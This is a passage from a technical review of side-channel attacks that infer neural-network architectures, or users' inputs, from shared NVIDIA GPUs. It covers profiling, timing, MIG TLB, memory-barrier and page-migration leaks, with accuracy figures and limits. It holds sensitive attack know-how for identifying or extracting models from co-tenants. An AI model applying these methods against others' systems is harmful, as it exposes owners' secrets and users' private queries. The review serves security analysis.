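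Some labels will be wrong, but the attacker can correct them more easily by comparing repetitions, because training runs the same sequence of layers thousands of times. The attacker can also check the labels against common design practice. For example, an activation function normally follows a convolution or fully connected layer, so an isolated activation in the middle of a convolution is probably a mistake. Once the sequence is clear, further classifiers estimate each layer's settings, such as its number of filters or neurons.

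This is reconstruction, because the attacker assembles the design from a list of known layer types instead of choosing from a list of complete designs. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) points out that such methods recognise only the layer types the attacker has prepared for. They also work poorly on rare layers and irregular connections, and they don't recover a design exactly. If an owner has invented a new kind of layer, the reconstruction is likely to substitute the most similar familiar one and so miss the most valuable part of the secret.

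All three victim models were simple chains of layers, the easiest designs to recover this way. They were also being trained during the attack, and *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) lists the need to observe training among the attack's practical limits. A company may train a model on its own machines and rent shared ones only to serve it.

The length of a time slice further limits the method. If the GPU ran the victim for one millisecond at a time, an H200 at full speed would finish about 12 layers of the earlier 32-layer example in each slice, or about 48 layers of the 128-layer example. The spy would get one reading for all of those layers together. Each layer takes longer with long prompts or during training, so the spy gets more readings per layer.

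Wei and colleagues used a driver that predated NVIDIA's restriction on the counters. The same spy would get an error message instead of readings on a current driver with default settings, so the study is little evidence of what an ordinary co-tenant can do now.

An administrator can reopen the leak, though. In both *Rendered Insecure* and *Leaky DNN*, the spy read only the counters for its own kernels, and the narrowest R610 permission appears to allow much the same access. On a time-sliced GPU, that permission may therefore give a co-tenant the access that the 2020 *Leaky DNN* attack required.

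### Naming a model from its profile

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues asked whether an attacker could succeed without the sequence of events. Their attacker has the victim's model as an executable file and runs it under nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler. In its aggregate mode, nvprof lists each kernel's number of calls and its total, average, shortest and longest times. It also summarises clock speeds, power and temperature, but doesn't record the order in which the kernels ran.

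The researchers collected 50 profiles of each of the 36 image models in a version of PyTorch's vision library, using a Quadro RTX 8000 that was running no other program. Each profile covered ten passes through the model. They trained classifiers on about three quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest. The best classifiers identified every model correctly, and several could do so from only three figures, such as the total time spent in one convolution kernel.

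Anwar and colleagues extended the work under the name InferNet. They used 60 models in the PyTorch software framework and 30 in TensorFlow, and added a Tesla T4 GPU rented through Google's Colaboratory service. The set included image models and language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Gemma. Because 24 designs appeared in both frameworks, the 90 models represent about 66 different architectures. The best classifier again scored 100% when trained on data from both frameworks.

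Much of this success comes from kernel names. NVIDIA's libraries contain many versions of the same operation and choose one according to the layer's type and size. In GoogLeNet, an image model, one kind of convolution kernel accounted for 32% of the GPU's time. InceptionV3, a later model in the same family, spent 39% of its time in a kernel that uses a different method of convolution. One classifier identified 57% of the models using only a list of which kernels were present, without timing data.

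The profiles also vary little between runs. Most classifiers were as accurate with one profile of each model as with 20. Adding a model to the list therefore takes about a minute, and an attacker could easily cover the models that companies are most likely to build on.

Many companies build on public models, so Anwar and colleagues tested whether modifying a model hides its origin. They replaced the final layers of the 56 PyTorch image models so that each chose between 10 categories instead of 1,000, then retrained the models on different images. The best classifiers still recognised every model. This supports the concern that a profile can reveal which public model a product started from, even when the weights are new.

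They also set half of each model's weights to zero, a form of pruning, and again reported 100%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because, as O'Brien Weiss and colleagues explain, PyTorch doesn't skip the calculations for weights pruned this way, so the GPU runs almost the same kernels as before. Pruning that removes whole filters or layers would change the matrix sizes and might make the original architecture harder to identify.

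Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker's equipment or software differed from the victim's:

| Condition | Exact model identified, best classifier | Family identified, same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU and framework | 100% | 100% |
| Recorded on the RTX 8000, tested on the T4 | 71.4% | 96.7% |
| Recorded on the T4, tested on the RTX 8000 | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| Recorded in PyTorch, tested in TensorFlow | 58.2% | 80.0% |
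| Recorded in TensorFlow, tested in PyTorch | 64.1% | 78.3% |

These figures slightly overstate the attack's accuracy, because they show the best of seven classifiers in each test. One of them, a random forest, identified every model on matching equipment but only 42.5% and 45.3% of models across the two GPUs. An attacker without access to the victim's kind of GPU wouldn't know beforehand which classifier to trust. Both GPUs are from NVIDIA's Turing generation, so the test doesn't cover a change to newer hardware. An attacker who can rent the right GPU and install both frameworks can avoid most of these difficulties by recording new profiles.

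In all of these experiments, the classifiers identified models from a fixed list and could not report that a model was missing from it. A correct answer from a list of 90 entries provides at most 6.5 bits of information.

The profiles contain more information than the classifiers used. Anwar and colleagues print part of a profile for ten passes through RoBERTa, a language model with about 355 million parameters. One matrix-multiplication kernel ran 720 times and another 240 times, or 72 and 24 times per pass. The greatest common divisor of 72 and 24 is 24, the number of layers in the large version of RoBERTa. Together, the two kernels account for four multiplications per layer, as expected when software combines three of the attention matrices into one.

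An analyst could make this calculation without having seen RoBERTa before. For 355 million parameters and 24 layers, the earlier formula gives a width of about 1,110. Allowing for a vocabulary table of ordinary size brings the estimate close to the true width of 1,024. An analyst can therefore partly reconstruct a transformer with identical layers even from an unordered profile. A design that mixes several kinds of layer would be harder to reconstruct from totals.

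### Who could collect such a profile

A co-tenant can't normally do what the attacker in these experiments did, because the attacker started the victim's program. A customer with a licensed copy of a model could, and so could someone who controls a device on which the owner has installed it. An operator running a tenant's container could collect similar information through the driver.

The two versions of the study differ on the permissions needed. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues call the need for administrator rights nvprof's "biggest drawback", but argue that attackers will often have them, for example when the model runs on a machine they own. Anwar and colleagues assume a user without administrator rights. They say some cloud services allow such users to profile programs, and that older NVIDIA software may still work inside containers.

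The host's driver enforces the restriction on counters, so using an old profiler inside a container doesn't remove it. But kernel names and times come from tracing, and ordinary users can generally trace their own programs even on current drivers. Permission is therefore a smaller obstacle for an attacker than access to the model owner's program. A co-tenant who could launch that program under a profiler would be a more serious problem than a side channel, because the program has to load the weights to run.

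Someone who can change files on the victim's machine can obtain the whole design. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues replaced the victim's copy of PyTorch with a modified one that behaved normally but also switched on PyTorch's own profiler. They then wrote a program that converted the profiler's record into PyTorch code for the same architecture. This is reconstruction, so it doesn't depend on a list of known models. It could work even if the owner had encrypted the model file but left the software library unprotected. An enterprise team that lets another group maintain its software images should therefore assume that group can see the architecture.

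### How much coarse telemetry reveals

Many more people can read a GPU's power or temperature than can profile a program on it. Anwar and colleagues tested these readings separately, using summaries of clock speeds, power, temperature and fan speed for the 60 PyTorch models. The best classifier identified 61.3% of the models, compared with less than 2% for random guessing. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other models, its guesses provided about 2.7 of the 5.9 bits of information needed to identify a model.

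Large differences between models are easy to see in these readings. On the T4, power reached 57 watts during the RoBERTa runs but 32 watts during the GoogLeNet runs. RoBERTa has roughly 60 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, which has about 6 million. Smaller differences are less reliable. The classifier that scored 61.3% had identified every profile in its training data, and the researchers concluded that it had partly learned conditions unrelated to the architecture. Temperature, for example, depends on what the GPU was doing beforehand.

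The test also differed from watching a service that runs continuously. The summaries came from a program that started, made ten passes and stopped. Longer runs produced more readings, with 13 clock readings for GoogLeNet and 31 for RoBERTa. If the classifier used these counts, part of its accuracy came from the length of the run, which an observer of a continuous service wouldn't see.

A record of how the readings change over time can be much more informative than a summary. Anwar and colleagues list an earlier attack by Patwari and colleagues that used traces of memory, CPU and GPU use to identify models from a list of 20 with 99% accuracy. That attack was on small edge devices, which run models much more slowly than a data-centre GPU, so each stage of a model lasts longer and is easier to see in periodic readings.

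In data centres, this kind of classification has mainly served to manage resources. The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge provides records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a university computing cluster. Each job has seven GPU readings: utilisation of the GPU and its memory, used and free memory, the temperatures of the chip and the memory, and power. Used and free memory add up to an almost constant total, so effectively only six readings are independent. The labels name the network each job was training and distinguish between close relatives such as VGG16 and VGG19. As in InferNet, participants have to identify a model from a list, but they use records an operator already keeps.

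A study from June 2026 also classified workloads from telemetry, using nine NVML signals sampled once a second. That rate is too slow to distinguish individual layers, so any information about the architecture has to come from averages.

Averages can still depend on depth. The two earlier transformer examples have the same number of weights, but the one with 128 layers launches four times as many kernels per pass, roughly 1,024 instead of 256. If the GPU is idle for one microsecond after each kernel, each pass takes about 0.3 milliseconds longer for the shallower model and 1.0 millisecond longer for the deeper one. The shallower model would use about 91% of the available memory bandwidth, and the deeper one about 73%. A monitoring tool could show this difference even at one reading per second.

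But the observer couldn't be sure that the model with lower bandwidth use was deeper. The shallower model would give the same average if it had no requests for about a fifth of the time. Software that launches kernels more efficiently would also reduce the gap between the two models, and a co-tenant's work would add to the readings. Training jobs are easier to classify than services because they usually run at a steady load for hours, while the load on a service varies with customer demand.

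*Energon* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that someone with only user-level access can infer a transformer's architecture from GPU power and temperature readings. Its attack identified the model's family with an average accuracy of more than 89% across language and image models. It also classified settings such as the number of layers and attention heads with a reported accuracy of 100%, including when other programs were running on the GPU.

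This result is more worrying for model owners than InferNet's, because a co-tenant in a container can often read the same signals. But the researchers tested publicly available, pre-trained models, in which the settings tend to change together. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each. A classifier that recognises BERT-large gets both numbers right, even if the readings contain no separate information about the heads, so it is still identifying a known combination of settings. Testing several models that differ only in their number of heads would show whether power readings can reveal this setting by themselves.

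### What carries over to a co-tenant

The profiling experiments are best treated as an upper bound on how well an observer can identify a model. If a privileged observer can recognise every model on a list under ideal conditions, a co-tenant with noisier readings can at most match that result on the same list. An owner should assume that an operator with profiling access can tell which public model a product is based on.

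This upper bound doesn't apply to reconstruction, which the classifiers never attempted. *InferNet*'s aggregate profiles also omit the order of the kernels, which a co-tenant might partly recover from its own series of readings. The spy in *Leaky DNN* therefore had some ordering information that the attacker in *InferNet* discarded, even though the *InferNet* attacker had more privileged access.

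A test of what co-tenants can learn today would need a current driver with default permissions, a spy in a separate account, a victim that serves varying traffic, and some architectures that the attacker had never recorded. None of the counter or profiling experiments met all these conditions. The 2018 and 2020 studies separated the spy from the victim realistically but used counters that NVIDIA has since restricted. EZClone and InferNet let the attacker run the victim's program.

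Some counters may remain available to ordinary users. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) used readings from the NVLink connections between GPUs, which concern tenants on separate chips. On a single shared GPU, a co-tenant without counter access can still time its own kernels, and the driver's permission settings don't prevent that.

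## Timing experiments on a time-shared GPU

When tenants take turns on a GPU, how long one tenant's work takes depends on what the others are running. In tests on three generations of NVIDIA cards, researchers used this timing to tell which of 20 known models another tenant was training. Nobody appears to have reconstructed an unseen design this way.

### How a delay carries information

A co-tenant's work can be delayed because it waited while another program held the GPU, in which case the delay shows how long that program's turn lasted. It can also be delayed because the other program evicted the co-tenant's data from a shared cache, the effect that *Leaky DNN* measured with counters. In that case, the delay shows how heavily the other program used memory.

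NVIDIA's restriction on counters prevents neither, because the delays arise in the scheduler and the caches, and any program can time itself, as developers' programs do whenever they tune their code. Kim and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA could restrict the timing function they used or make it less precise, but they expect attackers to find another clock.

An attacker may not need a clock. In *Invalidate+Compare*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) spied on the L2 cache using an instruction that discards a cached value without saving it. The spy changes a value in the cache, waits for the victim's turn to pass, then discards the value and reads it again. If the changed value comes back, the victim must have pushed it out to device memory. They used this method to recognise websites and keystrokes, but did not try it on neural networks. They avoided clocks partly because GPUs change speed. On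 an RTX 3080, a successful cache lookup at full speed takes about as many clock cycles as a failed one at a quarter of that speed.

Inspectors could also use this effect. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a GPU timed calculations and using the delays to infer how busy it is, without trusting its owner's counters. The paper adds that such monitoring must not reveal sensitive architectures.

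### Measuring a neighbour's turn

Kim and colleagues found that a program's turn on the GPU lasts at most about 2.1 milliseconds on all three cards they tested. If the program has only half a millisecond of work waiting, its turn ends after half a millisecond.

Their attack, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, measures this variation. The spy repeatedly runs a small kernel that is slightly too long for one turn, so the GPU splits it in two and runs the victim's turn between the parts. This delays the end of the spy's kernel by the length of the victim's turn plus about 0.2 milliseconds for switching.

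When the victim is busy, each of the spy's measurements takes just under 5 milliseconds, so the spy gets roughly 200 a second. That is 20 times DCGM's fastest sampling rate but far below the default rate of Nsight Systems.

The spy's kernel uses a single thread and almost no memory, so it barely competes for the caches. Dividing the caches between tenants wouldn't stop it, and a detector that looks for unusual cache activity would probably miss it. MPS removes this signal between two CUDA programs because they no longer take turns, but they then compete directly for the rest of the chip.

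### Twenty models on three cards

The victims were 20 image models from PyTorch's standard training example: eight VGG models, eight ResNet models and four versions of ShuffleNet. Many have similar architectures; VGG-11 and VGG-13, for example, differ by two layers. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 epochs of each model's training, where an epoch is one pass through the 4,000 training images. They trained an LSTM on the recordings and tested it on 50 new epochs of each model, first with the same images and then with different ones.

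They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of runs labelled ResNet-50 that really were ResNet-50) and recall (the share of real ResNet-50 runs that the classifier labelled correctly). The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is low if either measure is low. A classifier with 100% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 67%, not 75%.

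| GPU | Generation | F1, same training images | F1, different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing, 2018 | 94.90% | 94.04% |
| RTX 3080 | Ampere, 2020 | 93.73% | 93.53% |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace, 2022 | 95.75% | 94.43% |

The average is 94.40%. The spy had ordinary user rights, and all three machines ran drivers released after NVIDIA restricted access to the counters. The newest driver dates from April 2025. These results are therefore much better evidence of what a co-tenant can do today than the counter attacks of 2018 and 2020.

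The attack still identifies a model from a closed list, which reveals at most 4.3 bits. The victim models were also being trained, and none was a language model.

The recordings contain traces of the model's design. VGG-13 produced a longer run of nearly full turns than VGG-11. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers after each layer, produced extra turns of medium length. Someone could try to infer an unknown design from such patterns, but Kim and colleagues didn't attempt it.

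Inferring the depth of a large language model this way would be difficult. Suppose an H200 has the same limit of 2.1 milliseconds per turn. Both earlier transformer examples need at least 2.7 milliseconds per pass, so if the whole pass is queued, each takes one full turn and a second turn of 0.6 milliseconds. The spy would see the same pattern for 32 layers as for 128. If the GPU idles for a microsecond after each kernel, the second turn lasts about 0.9 milliseconds for the shallower model and 1.6 for the deeper one. The spy could then tell these two apart, but a shallow model with more weights could also produce the longer turn.

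### When the background load changes

Kim and colleagues also ran one, two or three copies of another program on the RTX 4090 during the attack. The table gives the F1 score for each combination of background load during the attacker's preparation and during the attack.

| Copies running during preparation | 1 during attack | 2 during attack | 3 during attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 75.4% | 50.2% |
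| 2 | 69.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |

The average over all nine combinations was 73.74%. It was 85.87% when the load stayed the same, and three copies lowered the result no more than one did. It fell to 67.67% when the load changed, with a worst case of 50.16%.

Changes in the background load hurt the classifier more than steady noise does, because it learns the victim's turns and the background together. With one other program running, the GPU may serve both that program and the victim before it returns to the spy, so the spy measures the sum of their turns. A classifier trained on these sums learns what VGG-13 plus one background program looks like. With three background programs, the sums are larger and the spy gets fewer readings during each of the victim's layers, so the pattern no longer matches the one the classifier learned, even though the victim is doing the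 same work.

Even the worst score is ten times better than random guessing among 20 models. An attacker could bring it closer to 86% by preparing several classifiers and picking the one that suits the current load. Ordinary users can often see how many programs are running with nvidia-smi.

However, the background programs in this test seem to have taken only short turns, since the unusually long measurements that the researchers discarded made up only 0.08% of the total. Another tenant training a large model would fill its turns and disturb the readings much more. The test also did not cover loads that change while the spy is recording, which one would expect on a busy cluster.

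### The same method on a data-centre GPU

All three cards were consumer models, but the method also works on an A100. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted the published code to spy on a 30-billion-parameter language model while it answered requests. The spy detected all 96 requests, while an identical spy on the server's other GPU detected none.

The spying was hard to overlook because continuous measurement slowed the victim by a factor of 4.7, from an average of 2.2 seconds per request to 10.5. Pausing for one millisecond between measurements reduced the factor to 3.0 with little loss of accuracy for the attacker. With a five-millisecond pause, the victim ran only 1.5 times slower, but the attacker's answers were barely better than chance.

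When two busy programs share a GPU equally, each should take about twice as long as it would alone. The slowdown was probably worse here because the victim's software launched many short kernels separately, and the spy's work could run between them. Software that queues more work at once might slow down less. An owner who tracks response times would notice a slowdown of this size, but would have trouble telling a spy from an ordinary busy neighbour.

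### NVIDIA's reply

Kim and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA and describe its response in their paper, published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and said that this threat, like similar side channels, is difficult to remove entirely without a significant loss of performance. It advised users with highly sensitive work to isolate it with MIG or confidential computing, so that untrusted programs don't share the same GPU.

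The 2018 disclosure led to a new driver. This reply leaves the decision to the operator. The model owner can ask for isolation or pay for a whole GPU, but can't fix the scheduler. Consumer cards like the three in the study don't offer MIG, so tenants who share one must move to another card to isolate their work. Kim and colleagues also propose turns of equal length, which operators could implement themselves.

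AMD and Intel GPUs take turns in a similar way. The researchers expect the attack to work on them too, but haven't tested it.

### TEXAS and the slowing of memory operations

*TEXAS*, Motta's July 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, took the other approach and measured how much a neighbour slows down particular memory operations. It used two spy programs. The first measures how long it takes to read data through the texture units, parts of the SM designed for graphics. The second measures how long it takes to copy data from device memory into an SM's own fast memory. The programs run one after the other because they would disturb each other's readings if they ran together. A classifier then combines the two recordings.

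The victims were 25 neural networks and five cryptocurrency mining programs running on an RTX 4070. The networks included image models, image generators and 13 transformers, such as GPT-2 and several Gemma and DeepSeek models. Each network ran in both training and normal use. Motta repeated part of the work on an RTX 3050 and an RTX 5070, retraining the classifiers for each card.

| Task on the RTX 4070 | Number of choices | F1 |
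|---|---|---|
| Type of program (such as image model, transformer or mining) | 5 | 0.94 |
| Family of transformer | 4 | 0.89 |
| Model within the Gemma family | 5 | 0.82 |
| Model within a group of DeepSeek models and one Qwen model | 4 | 0.74 |
| GRU or LSTM, two older designs for processing sequences | 2 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet with 121, 169 or 201 layers | 3 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion or a smaller version of it | 2 | 0.63 |

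TEXAS recognises the kind of model well but often confuses closely related models. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the last task in the table. At least some of these scores may be too high, because Motta took the validation data from later parts of the same recordings that supplied the training data.

TEXAS may not measure what Motta says it does. The thesis attributes the delays to two programs competing for the same hardware at overlapping times. But the programs ran without MPS, and according to NVIDIA, separate programs then take strict turns. The spies more likely detect what the victim leaves behind, such as an L2 cache full of the victim's data. That would also explain why the texture spy scored 0.93 by itself and the copying spy only 0.70. The texture spy's data fits in the L2 cache, where the victim can displace it. The copying spy reads from an area too large for the cache,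 so it has to fetch most of its data from device memory whether or not the victim has run.

Motta also attempted something closer to reconstruction. A second program was trained to estimate the number of convolutional layers from recordings of six image networks, plus some transformer and mining recordings as examples with few such layers. It was then tested on DenseNet-121, which has 120 convolutional layers and was not in its training data. The average estimate ranged from about 80 to 107, depending on the images and on whether the network was training, and the mean error was 27.9 layers.

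That is a poor result, because ignoring the recordings and guessing the average of the six training networks, about 97 layers, would have missed by only 23. The test was also easier than one on an unfamiliar design, since the training networks included DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201, which are deeper versions of the tested network. Motta calls the experiment a proof of concept and didn't tune the estimator, so a better one may be possible.

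### From architectures to users' inputs

Much of the 2026 research on shared GPUs targets information other than model architecture. In *PolicySniff*, the attacker tries to learn whether an AI agent has instructions to ask its user before taking a consequential action. The attacker knows the model, the task and both possible settings, and identified the correct setting 94% of the time in the main test.

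*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) targets users' conversations with models that use sparse attention, which saves time by looking back at only the most relevant parts of a text. The text determines which parts are used, and therefore the pattern of memory use. A spy on the same GPU inferred attributes of users' queries, such as the category of illness in a medical question, with 90.9% success, and recovered the model's responses with 87.3% success. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a spy on a second GPU that infers how long an answer is and whether the model refused. *Shape and Substance* (2026) cites earlier work on extracting architectures and explicitly shifts the focus to the private inputs of models that read images and text.

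One likely reason is that many services run models with public architectures, so the inputs are the main secret. Another is that newer designs do different work for different inputs. When Kim and colleagues gave their image networks new pictures, the F1 score hardly changed, because the networks launched much the same kernels for every picture. The model in *PolicySniff* is a mixture of experts, which sends each word fragment through a few of its many subnetworks, so its timing varies with the text even though its design is fixed.

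This variation makes the model's design harder to infer from a single recording, though it may also reveal that the model uses experts or sparse attention. The *PolicySniff* attacker needs a copy of the victim's model to prepare, so keeping the model private also makes that attack harder.

### Reconstruction from timing alone

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reconstructed an unseen architecture on a shared GPU from timing alone. The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues still uses *Leaky DNN*, the 2020 attack that read counters, as its representative example of stealing a design through the GPU's switches between programs. Jain and colleagues say timing attacks that create congestion on shared links can reveal only "coarse properties like model size or architecture". They set such attacks aside because they are concerned with stolen weights, but the attacks still matter to an owner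 whose secret is the architecture.

Recent attacks have recovered more of an unknown design, but under different conditions. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026) recovers layer types and settings from the timing of individual instructions, but the model runs in a protected area of an Intel CPU and the attacker interrupts it after every instruction. This requires control of the host machine, which a co-tenant doesn't have. ModelSpy, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, extracts complete architectures from several metres away by picking up a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, so it needs an antenna near the machine.

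*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest attack on large language models, which uses ordinary customer access to a model's online service rather than a shared GPU. The attack first estimates the model's width from the output probabilities the service reports. It then measures how long the first word of an answer takes to arrive, and uses this delay and the width to estimate the number of layers and parameters.

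In tests on 32 public models, the attack's estimate of the width was off by 23% on average. For models with at least three billion parameters, average errors in the estimated depth and parameter count reached about 53%, even when the width estimate was accurate. At that error, a model with 32 layers could appear to have 15 or 49. For models with billions of parameters, the attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens (word fragments), which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million. The timing measurements use only ten million of these tokens. The rest are used to estimate the width, a step that a service can block by not reporting probabilities. Renting a dedicated GPU would stop an attack by a co-tenant but has no effect on this one.

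## Experiments across hardware partitions, virtual machines and linked GPUs

NVIDIA advises tenants with highly sensitive work to isolate it with MIG, which gives each tenant separate hardware within the GPU. Researchers have nevertheless picked up signals across MIG partitions, between virtual machines that share a GPU, and between separate GPUs joined by NVLink. In two of these experiments, an attacker in one partition identified which of 20 language models was running in another. No attacker in any of the experiments reconstructed a design that they had never recorded.

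### What MIG divides

NVIDIA groups the SMs of a large GPU into clusters, and MIG assigns each whole cluster to one instance, along with a separate share of the memory system. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) quotes NVIDIA's A100 white paper, in which NVIDIA promises cloud customers "enhanced security" as well as predictable performance, so a customer can reasonably expect MIG to protect secrets.

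The division of the L2 cache almost always stops one instance from evicting another's data. Gu and colleagues monitored every part of one instance's cache while a program in another instance read data, wrote data and launched kernels, and none of these operations evicted anything. Only a program shutting down did, because that empties the L2 cache across the whole GPU. Attacks that depend on a victim evicting the spy's data, such as *Leaky DNN*, therefore fail between instances.

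However, Gu and colleagues found another leak through the divided cache, in which certain instructions in one instance slow down reads in another. The other attacks across MIG used parts of the system that NVIDIA doesn't list as divided. The best known is the PCIe link to the host, which *Veiled Pathways* used to build both a side channel and a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs signal to each other through shared hardware. According to Gu and colleagues, attacks of this kind have assumed that the victim is training a model or that its model doesn't fit in GPU memory. An ordinary inference service keeps its model in GPU memory and sends little over PCIe, so these attacks should reveal much less about it.

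### Address translation on Ampere GPUs

Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations in its memory. Looking up a translation is slow, so the chip keeps recent ones in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). NVIDIA doesn't document the TLBs, but Zhang and colleagues worked out their structure by changing a translation in memory and checking whether the GPU used the old version or the new one.

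The researchers found three levels of TLB on the A30 and A100, two Ampere data-centre cards. The first two levels serve a pair of SMs or a cluster, so MIG separates them. The third serves the whole chip. When the researchers repeated their tests inside a MIG instance, the third level was as large as on an undivided GPU, and one instance could evict another's translations. Memory accesses took under 850 clock cycles when the translation was in a TLB and almost always more than 1,250 when it wasn't, so a tenant could detect an eviction by timing its own memory accesses.

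*Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), a proposal for faster hardware, points out that sharing this TLB can give more entries to whichever instance needs them, but also makes the instances compete for entries.

An ordinary model hardly uses the shared level once it is running. The second-level TLB of each cluster has 2,048 entries, each of which can hold 16 translations for 2 MB pages. It can therefore cover

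2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB

of memory, and no MIG instance on these cards had more than 40 GB. For this reason, the main demonstration was a covert channel, in which a planted program deliberately created traffic that a normal one wouldn't. On Puzl Cloud, a commercial service, it carried about 31,000 bits per second between two accounts on the same A100 with 99.8% accuracy. It still carried 25,000 when the sending account was also training an image model.

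The 2023 study also identified machine-learning frameworks, the software that people use to build and run models. The researchers recorded the first 30 seconds of training ResNet-50 in six frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, 100 times each. Their classifier identified the right framework every time. Later papers disagree about what this part of the study achieved. Gu and colleagues say the method can identify a victim's image model, which this experiment did not test.

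They then changed the model to VGG-16, the training images, or both, and the classifier still identified the framework correctly every time. These changes made little difference to the pattern in PyTorch. This helps identify which framework a neighbour uses, but it suggests that the signal reveals little about the architecture, at least in PyTorch. TensorFlow's patterns changed more, so someone might be able to tell models apart there. Zhang and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary and didn't try this.

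The researchers reported the shared TLB to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket but had told them nothing more when they published a year later. NVIDIA has since said its next generation, Hopper, mitigates the leak. Gu and colleagues repeat that statement but don't report testing it. Dividing the TLB requires a hardware change, so it will stay shared on A30 and A100 cards already in use.

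### Kernel launches on Hopper GPUs

Hopper has a different leak, which is more useful for identifying models. It comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a program finish its earlier reads and writes before it starts later ones. Gu and colleagues found that a barrier in one MIG instance affects the L2 partitions of all the others. On Hopper, launching a kernel triggers barriers automatically, so a spy in another instance can detect launches by timing certain reads. These reads take about 0.7% longer on average when a neighbour launches kernels continuously.

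The researchers first saw signs of the leak in NVIDIA's profiler. They profiled a program that did almost nothing and counted about 2,000 requests to its L2 cache. When a program in another instance launched kernels, the count rose to 43,000, nearly all of them barriers. A tenant with permission to read counters inside its own partition may therefore also see some of its neighbours' activity, though the timing attack doesn't need this permission.

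The signal depends on how often kernels start. Changing the number of threads in each kernel didn't affect it as long as the launch rate stayed the same. The spy therefore measures the size of a layer's matrices only indirectly, because a larger matrix takes longer to multiply and so delays the next launch.

To test the attack, the researchers ran 20 public language models one at a time on an H100, with varied prompts, and recorded 300 three-second traces of each model from another instance. They trained a classifier on four fifths of the traces, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every trace had been tested. The average F1 score was 94.28%.

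The models were small, with at most about three billion parameters, and some were compressed to fit in a partition. Each handled one request at a time (a batch size of one). Gu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because customers who rent a fraction of a GPU probably have light traffic. Services with many users normally combine requests, which changes how long each kernel takes, and the study doesn't show how well the classifier would work in that case. The spy and the victim were also the only tenants on the GPU. When two other tenants launched 3,000 kernels a second, the signal could carry only about half as much information, but the researchers didn't measure identification under these conditions.

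Part of the accuracy probably came from the models' behaviour rather than their architectures. The 20 models included Qwen3-0.6B and Luth-0.6B-Instruct, which is the same model with further training in French and has the same architecture. If the classifier could only guess between them, both would have scored about 50%, but the scores varied too little across the models for that to have happened. It must have found some other difference, perhaps in the length of their answers. In the same study, the exact number of tokens one model had written could be determined in 97.4% of cases.

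This makes the result harder to interpret for a company that has retrained a public model. A classifier that distinguishes a retrained model from its original might fail to connect a product with the model it came from. In *InferNet*, where the attacker had detailed profiles, retraining didn't hide the origin. Nobody has reported the equivalent test across MIG partitions.

The signal might also say something about a design that isn't on any list. Suppose a MIG instance has a quarter of an H200's memory bandwidth and runs the two earlier transformer examples:

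| | 32 layers, width 4096 | 128 layers, width 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time for one pass | 10.7 milliseconds | 10.7 milliseconds |
| Shortest time for one layer | 336 microseconds | 84 microseconds |
| Kernels in one pass, at 8 per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Kernels per second | About 24,000 | About 95,000 |

Gu and colleagues took a reading every 200 microseconds, which is too slow to follow individual layers in either model. But the delay grew with the launch rate, so the deeper model should produce a higher average delay. An observer who knew the approximate size of the weights could use that average to estimate the number of layers. The estimate would be rough, because different software divides the same layer into different numbers of kernels, and some serving software sends a whole pass to the GPU as one prepared bundle.

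The attack largely fails on Ampere cards. Barriers still cross partitions on the A30 and A100, but kernel launches don't trigger them. Copying or freeing memory does, as does starting or closing a program, but these happen much less often than kernel launches while a model is answering requests. The covert channel still works on Ampere. An H200 behaved like the H100, and changing the driver made no difference on Ampere or Hopper. A tenant who moved from an A100 to an H100 to escape the shared TLB, which leaked the framework in use, would therefore be exposed to a leak that identifies the model.

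NVIDIA acknowledged the report in July 2025 and asked for three months before publication. It gave the researchers no plan for Hopper but said its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate MIG instances more strongly and weaken the signal. A weaker signal may still be enough for a patient attacker, and the researchers did not test any Blackwell cards.

### Page migration on Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's GH200, also called Grace Hopper, combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. If it reads the same region often enough, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory, a process called page migration. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two ways that page migration leaks information across MIG instances.

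One is in the hardware, where all MIG instances share the chip's 256 counters that track these reads. When a neighbour's reads take over a counter the spy was using, the spy's data doesn't move when it should.

The other is in the driver, which handles migrations for every tenant. A migration can wait for a neighbour's requests to finish or for another operation to release a lock. The spy triggers migrations of its own data and times each one.

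The researchers used the driver's delays to identify language models. They used the same 20 models as Gu and colleagues and recorded 100 traces per model, each 48 seconds long. Their five classifiers had F1 scores ranging from 91.9% to 93.7%.

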